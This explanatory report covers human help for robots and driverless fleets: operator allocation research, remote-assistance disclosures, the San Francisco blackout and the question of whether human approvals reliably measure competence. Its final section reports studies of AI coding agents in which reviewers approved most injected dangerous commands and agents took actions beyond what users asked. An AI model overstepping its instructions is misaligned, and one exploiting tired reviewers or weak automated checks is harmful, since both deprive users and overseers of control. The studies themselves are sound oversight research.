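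The contextual system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes. Its cost was 1 to 19 per cent below the original system's on each route, and about 12 per cent below it over all eight together. The reductions were largest on the routes with the highest costs, presumably because the vehicle is more likely to need a busy operator on a longer trip.

The two systems also learned differently over 200 trips. When the weather and time of day stayed fixed, the original system learned more slowly than the contextual one but eventually used the right level for every action it took. When they varied, its score kept fluctuating and fell as low as 70 per cent, while the contextual system still reached 100. The original system also asked for help about twice as often. These tests favour the contextual system because its model included the conditions that affected the simulated operators.

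### Can the planner observe the operator's condition?

The contextual system's design assumes that each operator's condition is always known. This is realistic for conditions that a fleet's computers can record, such as who is on a call, how many vehicles are waiting and how good each connection is, and the experiments relied mainly on information of this kind. Fatigue, inattention and lack of skill are much harder to observe, although they are a large part of the reason for no longer assuming a single, unchanging human.

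*Attune* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that records where people look while they supervise several robots. The operator then watches a replay and explains why their gaze shifted. Gaze patterns varied, and the tool needs the operator's explanations. This suggests that an eye tracker alone would not show whether an operator who looks away from a robot is distracted or checking another one.

A system can instead estimate each person's abilities from their results. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) did this with real people. Its system estimates each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and updates the estimates after every failure the operator handles. It assigns each new failure based on these estimates, the failure's urgency, the operator's past speed and how much of the work they have already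 done.

Twenty people worked in pairs, with one person next to a nursing robot and the other at a screen. They solved sudoku puzzles and stopped to help when the robot had trouble collecting medicines. The pairs resolved 85 per cent of failures in time, compared with 69 per cent when the system assigned failures at random. The difference between the two operators in time spent helping fell from 132 seconds to 34, and they solved sudokus at the same rate. However, only the person next to the robot could move objects that were too large for it to grip. Random assignment presumably sent some of these to the person at the screen, and a simple rule to prevent that would have been a harder comparison. Genua and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture fatigue.

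A practical planner could observe operators' workload and connections directly and infer their skill and fatigue from results. Mahmud and colleagues leave it to future work to handle operators whose condition can't be observed directly.

### Many robots and few helpers

The contextual system plans for one vehicle and treats the other vehicles' demand for help as part of its surroundings. When several robots need help at once, the fleet also needs a rule for which one to help first.

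*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed assigning people to robots by priority. At every step, each robot gets a priority score based on its own situation. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and longer if its priority remains high. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot without a helper, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help. In the version that Hoque and colleagues recommend, robots that are stuck come first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots likely to get stuck. Initially, however, this version ignores stuck robots so that people can spend their time on demonstrations that improve the policy all the robots share.

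They measured success by *return on human effort*, the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of the fleet}}{1+\text{total human time}}$$

for M people and N robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the recommended ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors were programs. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, it was better by only a small margin. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot trained on their choices can be uncertain when it doesn't need help.

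The ranking was also less successful at training the robots. When Hoque and colleagues tested the trained policies without further demonstrations, robot hands completed about 6,000 tasks after training with the recommended ranking and about 7,400 after random allocation of a similar amount of human time. But for two walking robots, the recommended ranking did better.

Adding supervisors helped only up to a point. On the walking tasks, 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25, and 10 gave the best return. A single supervisor spent all their time on stuck robots and still fell behind. Each reset took five steps, so with 100 robots, one person falls behind if each robot gets stuck more than once in 500 steps.

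Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors are equally good, understand every situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. Later work relaxes some of its assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) considers supervisors who differ from one another. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2024) addresses unreliable connections and redundant data, such as when several people demonstrate the same thing to different robots. It reports a return on human effort up to 3.37 times that of earlier methods, again in simulation.

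In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), robots bid for help from one person whose skill is unknown. A robot's bid is the reward it expects with human help minus the reward it expects alone. The highest positive bid wins, and all the robots learn from how well the person does. Bids also include a bonus for learning about the person, because one robot's minor task can show whether the person can be trusted with another robot's important one. Four robots that had to cross a simulated city had an average cost of 132 each, compared with 200 for a method that assumed the person's success rates were known. Each robot had two minutes to compute a bid, which is too slow for driving, though Costen and colleagues expect faster code to shorten this time. The method also assumes that the person's performance never changes.

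Both rankings and bids have a more basic limitation. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove that when software agents share one human, no ranking based on each agent's own state is always optimal, because the best request to answer first depends on all the others waiting.

Suppose one person can answer one robot's request per minute. Robot A has stopped, and each minute it waits adds a penalty of 1. Robots B and C do more important work, so each minute of delay adds a penalty of 10, but both have two minutes of other work to do before they need an answer. If only A and B are waiting, the person should help A first, since B will still get its answer in time. If C is also waiting, helping A first would leave B or C without an answer until the third minute, for a penalty of 10. Helping B and C first adds a penalty of only 2, because A waits two minutes longer. The best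 order for A and B therefore depends on whether C is waiting, even though their own situations are the same in both cases.

Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average result was within 0.07 per cent of the optimum. Their model assumes that the human's answers are always correct, so it leaves out fatigue and differences in skill. In robotics, Mahmud and colleagues leave matching people to robots across a fleet for future work. In 2026, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* still listed competition for an operator's attention as an open problem.

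Another option is to divide the human work by role. In the usual arrangement in *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve real robots. A floor operator watches the robots, resets them and marks the ones that need a takeover. A predictive model can also mark them. The second person then controls the marked robot through a virtual-reality headset, without walking between machines. The floor operator learns how the robots tend to behave, but still has to watch all twelve.

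## How do driverless taxi and delivery fleets use remote human help?

In the simulations by Mahmud and colleagues, a delivery vehicle could have a distant operator drive it through a school zone. Commercial driverless fleets in the United States rarely allow such *remote driving*, in which the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. They usually rely on *remote assistance*, in which a vehicle that is unsure sends a question to a person and decides how to use the answer while it continues to drive itself.

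Much of the public information about remote help comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to them in February 2026. All seven replied within about two months, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and outsiders have not checked most of the figures. Waymo, a robotaxi company with more than 3,000 vehicles, is a partial exception. It says the certification organization TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines.

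### One request from start to finish

Waymo's letter describes the procedure in the most detail. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it is confident enough to go on. The request may be for a simple check, such as whether the cabin is clean, or for a path around an obstacle. Software sends it to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Assistants do not watch a car before it sends a request. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat* (2026) described the requests as mostly multiple-choice questions.

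The car keeps driving while the assistant looks at the scene, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. In some situations, though, it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that a car asking for confirmation at a traffic light without power stays where it is until an assistant handles the request. An optional question can go unanswered with little harm, but a car that must wait for an answer can be left standing in the road for as long as the queue lasts.

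Waymo says the answer arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the assistant's thinking time. Markey also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not give it.

The car then checks the advice and can follow, delay or reject it. In a video Waymo cites, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make room, the assistant suggests merging back into traffic, and the car does so. The assistant then waits for a request from another vehicle, and Waymo logs the exchange.

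May Mobility and Motional also run driverless or partly driverless taxi services. Their vehicles can propose a plan for a remote assistant to approve, which is close to verified autonomy. For example, a Motional car that encounters unusual traffic controls in a pickup area stops, requests help and sends its plan. The assistant may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.

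### Where assistance ends and driving begins

*Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement by Waymo, takes the position that remote humans advise its vehicles rather than control them. But two of the seven companies have tools that let a remote person move a vehicle directly.

Tesla's letter describes direct control as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained US employees prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, from a fast road onto the shoulder. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

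The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters because the connection has a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which Markey's office wrote from the letters and follow-up questions, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and about 4 metres at 30 miles per hour. With remote assistance, the vehicle can still brake by itself during the delay.

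| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control? | Staff location | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | United States | 200 ms |
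| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car | Up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Only the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Markey objected most strongly to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. These staff hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places they support. Only US staff handle collisions and other complex events. Markey's office argues that distance adds delay and that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American driving test. Waymo's figures show that distance does add delay, but an extra tenth of a second hardly matters if the person then takes several seconds to answer. The concern about road rules is more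 serious, because many of the questions staff answer are about what a sign or signal requires.

The companies also described how they manage staff fatigue. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work less than 8 hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and answer a questionnaire beforehand about whether they are rested and sober. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Waymo lets assistants log out when they are tired and reassigns their work automatically.

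These arrangements partly answer the earlier question of whether a planner could observe an operator's condition. Waymo's dispatch software already has each assistant's certificates and availability, and could pass this information to a planner. Information about fatigue comes mostly from what staff report and supervisors notice.

### What the companies kept back

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles get human help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information. May Mobility added that companies count these events differently, so a comparison could mislead.

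Markey's office concluded that the refusals cast doubt on how autonomous the vehicles are. That would be easier to judge if the number of help requests were public, but one total per company would not settle the question. A request to check whether a passenger left something on the seat would count the same as a request from a car that cannot get past a fire engine.

Waymo reported that its rate of requests per mile has fallen over time, but did not give the rate. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, a drop it credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These shares do not show whether Motional's cars need less help overall. If all other kinds of request had stayed at their 2022 level, the total would have fallen by almost nine tenths, but the obstacle share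 would also have dropped if the other kinds had grown.

### How many requests can 70 people answer?

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any given time, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. It does not give the average time that an assistant spends on a request, only that an interaction typically lasts seconds. If that average is 30 seconds, the assistants can handle

$$70\times\frac{3600}{30}=8{,}400$$

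requests an hour, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 vehicles. The result depends heavily on the assumed time.

| Average time per request | Requests an hour, 70 people | Requests an hour per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25,200 | 8.4 |
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 2.8 |
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | 0.7 |

Waymo also reports in its letter that its cars drive more than 4 million miles and make 400,000 paid trips a week. That averages about 24,000 miles and 2,400 trips an hour. At 30 seconds a request, the staff could answer about one request every 3 miles, or three to four per trip.

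These upper limits assume that every assistant is always busy. In practice, assistants need some idle time, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue grows quickly when nobody is free. The limits also cover only the requests that assistants handle. Waymo's cars resolve most of their own questions before an answer arrives, so they could be sending far more. The staffing figure is therefore consistent with cars that seldom need help and with cars that ask on almost every trip.

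Remote help for these fleets relies on vehicles needing it at different times, but in December 2025, a large part of one city's fleet needed help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars could also ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer.

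According to the timeline in Waymo's filing, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day except where the power was still off.

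Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met California's definition of a *stoppage event*, a stop of two minutes or more in which a driverless vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it can't be sure help was needed in every case.

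Some public accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's figures, since 4 per cent of 1,593 stops is about 64.

A rough calculation shows how a queue could produce stops of this length. Suppose that all 829 cars were out together, that all 70 assistants worked only for them, and that each answer took half a minute. The staff could then answer 140 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer once every 5.9 minutes. If each car drove for 3 minutes between signals where it needed confirmation, the time it spent standing at each one would be

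$$\frac{829\times 0.5}{70}-3\approx 2.9\ \text{minutes}$$

Without a queue, it would be half a minute. The real numbers are not public. Fewer cars on the road would have shortened the waits, and requests from other cities would have lengthened them. Cars cannot send another request while they wait, which limits the queue, but only because hundreds of them are stationary.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers moved by hand and declines to speculate about the rest. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had told the commission three weeks earlier that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

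Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended the service sooner, but the cars were also designed to wait for a person, so they blocked the road when there weren't enough staff to respond.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked others. Helpers may therefore have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard to do if each request goes separately to whoever is available. Research on assigning people to robots has begun to account for such dependencies.

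In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. By the end of January, it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that had lost power, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests.

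This change gives the cars more autonomy at dark signals, partly because asking for help had become too burdensome. It may well be justified. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but did not say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed. Waymo also has not published how often an assistant told a car not to cross when it would otherwise have gone, which is the important number for judging the change.

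### The school bus

During the power cut, answers came too late. In another case, an answer was wrong.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its stop sign extended and red lights flashing. According to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026), by early February 2026 people had reportedly documented more than 20 Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and six in Atlanta. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation.

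In March the board published an account of a Waymo car that passed a school bus while students were boarding and the bus's stop sign was out. According to a summary by Markey's office in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The summary does not name the city, and it covers only one incident, so it does not show how many of the other cars had asked anyone for help. If most had not, the main problem was in the cars' own software.

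All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office treats the incident as evidence against that assurance and asks whether the remote assistant had a US driving licence, whether the information was out of date, and why the car followed the advice. A quarter-second delay is unlikely to explain the incident, since a bus takes much longer than that to load.

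The third question shows a weakness in the safeguard. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist about to enter the path. But if it asks for help because it cannot tell what a sign or signal means, it has no independent way to check the answer. Its veto therefore helps prevent collisions but is least reliable on the questions it most needs a person to answer. For example, its sensors may show a clear path past a stopped bus just before a child steps out.

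No company has published how often its assistants are wrong. At full capacity, with each request taking 30 seconds, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about eight wrong answers an hour across Waymo's fleet. Many would be harmless, such as misjudging whether a cabin is clean. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and speed. It immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake and retrains them, but it can do this only for mistakes it notices.

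### Pavement delivery robots

Small delivery robots move at about walking pace, so one that stops to wait for help is usually only a nuisance, unless it is on a crossing. This makes direct remote control easier to justify than for a car.

The amount of help has varied widely between operators. Kiwi, which delivered food to students in Berkeley, California, told the San Francisco Chronicle in 2019 that staff in Colombia sent each robot new directions every 5 to 10 seconds. It said one person could handle up to three robots. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, has advertised its robots as 99 per cent autonomous.

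The meaning of Starship's figure depends on its unit. If it refers to time, a 30-minute delivery needs 18 seconds of help, and one person could serve at most 100 robots if their requests never overlapped. If it refers to deliveries, 99 in 100 need no help. If it refers to distance, a person controls the robot for 10 metres in every kilometre, which could include all of its road crossings. A competence-aware planner would distinguish these cases because it records the need for help separately for each situation.

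### Rules on remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill on where remote staff may work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill would set national standards to stop driverless vehicles from impeding emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

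California already regulates some of this. Zoox told Markey that it trains its remote staff to the requirements of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nuro told him that the department reviews its California assistants and adds them to its permits. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report stoppage events. From July 2026, a state law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, also requires driverless vehicles to have a voice link between emergency workers and a remote person. None of these rules sets a minimum number of staff per vehicle, though staffing was the weak point in the power cut.

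Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, comes closest to the structure of verified autonomy. Each driverless vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to decide. It must also refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. A separate regulation on remote driving came into force in December 2025 for a trial period.

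In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator for vehicles that travel without anyone in charge on board. Under the Act, a vehicle doesn't count as driving autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that occasionally gets advice from a remote worker can therefore still count as self-driving. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for trial passenger services before then.

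### How the practice fits the planning model

Most of these arrangements have a counterpart among the four levels of autonomy.

| Level | Closest practice in a driverless fleet |
|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | An employee retrieves the vehicle, or a Tesla operator drives it at up to 10 mph |
| 1, verified | The vehicle waits for confirmation, or for approval of its plan |
| 2, supervised | No close equivalent in the remote assistance that most of the companies describe |
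| 3, unsupervised | Ordinary driving |

The gap at level 2 means that the cars cannot learn from overrides. Waymo's assistants do not watch a car between requests, so they cannot override a mistake when the car is confident and sends no request. Companies have to find those mistakes in other ways, such as through crash reports, complaints and test drives with a safety driver.

Remote assistance also differs from level 1 in two respects that the original transition function leaves out. An answer may not arrive in time, and the vehicle may reject it. If r is the chance that an answer arrives within one time step and v is the chance that the vehicle accepts an approval, the level 1 line would become

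$$\bar T = r\,v\,\lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s')+\big(1-r\,v\,\lambda(\text{approval})\big)[s'=s]$$

This is the published version when r and v are both 1. If the vehicle always eventually gets and accepts an approval, but r falls to 0.1 for each half-minute, it waits five minutes on average. The contextual system by Mahmud and colleagues could represent this because its model can include how many other vehicles need help. It could then send cars around the dark signals as the queue grew. It could let them cross alone only if their autonomy profile already permitted that.

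The answers also differ in meaning: an approval in a competence-aware system shows that a person accepts an action, while many remote answers supply a fact about the road, such as whether a lane is closed. A planner designed for a fully known state has no way to use such a fact. The extension to partially observed problems would fit better, because an answer could then change the probability of each possible state.

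The letters do not show that any fleet learns its level of autonomy from its assistants' answers. Motional comes closest, since its human-reviewed plans can become training data for the whole fleet, with the aim of needing less help over time. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. Both approaches could improve the vehicles' driving or lead engineers to change the rules for asking. Neither company describes a vehicle that decides whether to ask by predicting how a person will respond. Waymo decided centrally to reduce confirmation requests after the power cut, rather than having each vehicle qualify through gated exploration.

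Companies may have such systems and keep them secret, as they do with the number of requests. If a fleet did learn from these answers, it would have recorded the wrong answer about the school bus as correct unless somebody caught the mistake, and its cars would have become slightly more likely to pass the next school bus.

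## Is human approval a reliable measure of what a robot can do?

Basich and colleagues accept that a competence-aware system is only as competent as its human authority believes it to be, and they discuss lost autonomy as the consequence. Three years after the framework first appeared, Mahmud and colleagues wrote that it treats the human as a "stationary black box oracle", meaning a source of answers that never changes and that the robot never checks.

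A supervisor can err by refusing something the robot does well or by approving something it does badly. Unnecessary refusals create extra work, which the supervisor at least notices, but a mistaken approval may cause no trouble for months and then lead to a crash.

The formal definitions do not distinguish a supervisor who approves too much from a good one. Consistency measures only how often people follow their own rules, so a supervisor who approves everything is perfectly consistent. The convergence proofs still apply, but they guarantee only that the robot learns to predict this supervisor's responses.

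### Failures that leave no record

Suppose that a robot fails in 5 per cent of its attempts at a manoeuvre, and that its supervisor misses four failures in five. In 1,000 supervised attempts, the robot fails 50 times. The supervisor overrides 10 of these failures and misses 40, such as a scraped kerb or a cyclist who had to brake. The robot records 10 overrides in 1,000 attempts, so it estimates an override rate of 1 per cent. More attempts will confirm this estimate, which is correct for overrides but is only a fifth of the failure rate.

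Very different robots and supervisors can produce the same override rate. Let f be the share of attempts that would fail, d the share of those failures that the supervisor catches, and u the share of sound attempts that the supervisor overrides anyway. The override rate is then

$$o = f\,d + (1-f)\,u$$

The robot can measure how often its supervisor takes over (o), but it does not know how often it fails (f), how often the supervisor catches a failure (d) or how often the supervisor takes over unnecessarily (u). A takeover rate of 1 per cent fits the robot in the example. It also fits a robot that fails once in 100 attempts under a supervisor who catches every failure, and a robot that never fails but has a nervous supervisor who takes over once in 100 attempts.

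The robot could in principle learn about failures the person missed from their consequences, but in this framework feedback changes only its predictions about the person. In the Amherst model, for example, every turn succeeds. If a real car used that model and sometimes failed to turn correctly, feedback would never correct the model.

The table uses the Amherst costs for human effort and adds a cost of 1,000 for each failure that nobody prevents. It assumes that a human driver never fails and that a failure does no harm if the supervisor catches it.

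| Level | Cost in the robot's model | Actual cost with this supervisor | Actual cost with a supervisor who catches every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Supervised | 1.1 | 41.1 | 1.5 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With the inattentive supervisor, the robot ranks the three levels in exactly the wrong order. It also qualifies easily for unsupervised autonomy, because its override rate of 1 per cent is far below the 5 per cent limit in the truck simulation. With the attentive supervisor, the rate would be 5 per cent and the robot would not qualify. A person still has to grant the new level, but someone who has missed 40 of 50 failures has seen little reason to refuse.

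### What silence can mean

When a supervisor does nothing, the robot records silence, whether the supervisor approved of the manoeuvre, was not watching, or noticed the problem too late to act.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. A competence-aware system would have recorded no objection from her while she was on her phone, the same signal it gets from a driver who watches the road and is happy with the car's driving.

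Lapses also happen to people who mean to pay attention. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarizes research showing that people supervising automation struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, and that their minds wander when the task is monotonous. Drivers who lose track of the traffic around them need time to reorient themselves, and they may not have enough if the automation fails unexpectedly.

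*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* distinguishes planned handovers, in which the car warns the driver, from *silent failures*, in which it gives no warning, for instance because it has misread an object in the road. Most mistakes by a competence-aware car under supervision would presumably be silent failures, since the car chose the manoeuvre because it predicted success. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 27 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to notice a mistake and react. If the mistake causes a collision after one second, even a careful driver with that reaction time would override the car too late.

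An override that comes in time may still go badly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which Navarro and colleagues compared how drivers avoided obstacles with automatic steering and with manual driving. Drivers who took over from the automatic steering were less stable, swerved further to the side and came closer to a collision. The competence-aware planner makes the same predictions for an emergency takeover as for a planned handover, so it probably overestimates how much protection supervision gives.

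How closely people watch a system also depends on how much they trust it, and trust can change for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites research in which drivers of partly automated cars increasingly did things other than driving while at the wheel. In a study by Teoh, people who heard the names of five such systems were most likely to think it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot". A new name could lower a car's override rate without any change to its sensors or software.

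### Overrides for comfort and courtesy

Nordhoff's own study shows that drivers take over for many reasons. She interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which both require constant supervision, and sorted their answers into 35 categories. A program then counted how often words for each reason appeared close to words for switching the system off. The table lists some of these reasons.

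| Reason for taking over | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Driver expected the system to fail | 138 |
| Passenger was uncomfortable | 28 |
| Car drove in an unnatural way | 22 |
| Driver enjoys driving | 17 |
| Trip was too short, or driver was in a hurry | 14 |
| Other road users might be confused or angry | 12 |
| Driver could not name a reason | 8 |
| Driver was embarrassed | 2 |

These are mentions in interviews, so they do not show how often drivers make each kind of override on the road. Nordhoff also recruited the drivers from online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent of them were men. But the answers make it very unlikely that u, the share of sound attempts that people override, is zero.

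A passenger's unease is a good reason for the car to drive differently, and Basich counts trust as part of competence. But unease is not evidence that the car would have failed, and a competence-aware car records an override prompted by unease in the same way as one that prevented a failure.

Even the overrides in the first row are ambiguous. These drivers took over because they trusted their own skill more than the car's. Some of them were probably right, but we can't tell which, because they intervened before the car could complete the manoeuvre.

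The two errors can also offset each other in the override rate. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example still misses four failures in five but also overrides 4 per cent of sound attempts, perhaps out of impatience. The override rate rises to 4.8 per cent, close to the true failure rate of 5 per cent. However, only about one override in five prevents a failure, so the robot would mostly learn where its supervisor overrides sound attempts.

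### How often people stop a bad request

The most detailed recent figures on approval come from software. AI coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before they run a command, an arrangement that closely resembles verified autonomy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its own coding agent accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

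A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests are unsafe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while an automated check by a language model blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

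In the equation, d was 0.136 for these testers, so the supervisor in the earlier example, who catches one failure in five, would have been better than average.

Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A robot that learns from refusals would count this drop as progress. If 5 in every 100 of its requests were dangerous, refusals of those requests would fall from 0.85 to 0.25 per cent of all requests, and the robot would seem more than three times as safe without having improved. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through fastest presumably reach 50 requests soonest, which could account for some of the drop.

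Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and outsiders have not repeated the study. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, whereas a driver's own safety is at stake. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the earlier article, the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

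People did much better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which analysed how 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked about 60 per cent of those 7. They had far fewer requests to review than many users of coding agents, and the tasks were familiar ones such as email and purchases.

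Another group in the same study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions than the people who reviewed every action, by 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. These results matter for gated exploration, which also asks people for standing permissions, because Yan's participants mostly avoided deciding in advance and then approved many of the bad requests when they came.

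People can judge a request only if they understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. If a car asks its driver "May I edge out?", the request is easier to understand, but the driver still can't tell from it whether the car has detected a nearby cyclist.

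Some evidence also suggests that people save their attention for decisions that seem important. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests, although people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. A robot's request for a new level of autonomy is more like a plan because it is rare and has lasting effects, so it may get closer scrutiny than a request to make one turn. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often, so some of the supervision had moved from approvals to overrides.

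Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on the risk they see, how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are. If drivers are similar, d changes from hour to hour, and a robot that treats d as fixed will mistake this variation for a change in its own performance.

### Ways to check the human's answers

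Basich and colleagues propose training and standard criteria for feedback as remedies, but they did not test them on real people. Clear criteria could plausibly reduce overrides caused by impatience or embarrassment. They are less likely to help with missed failures, since a driver whose mind wanders usually knows the rules.

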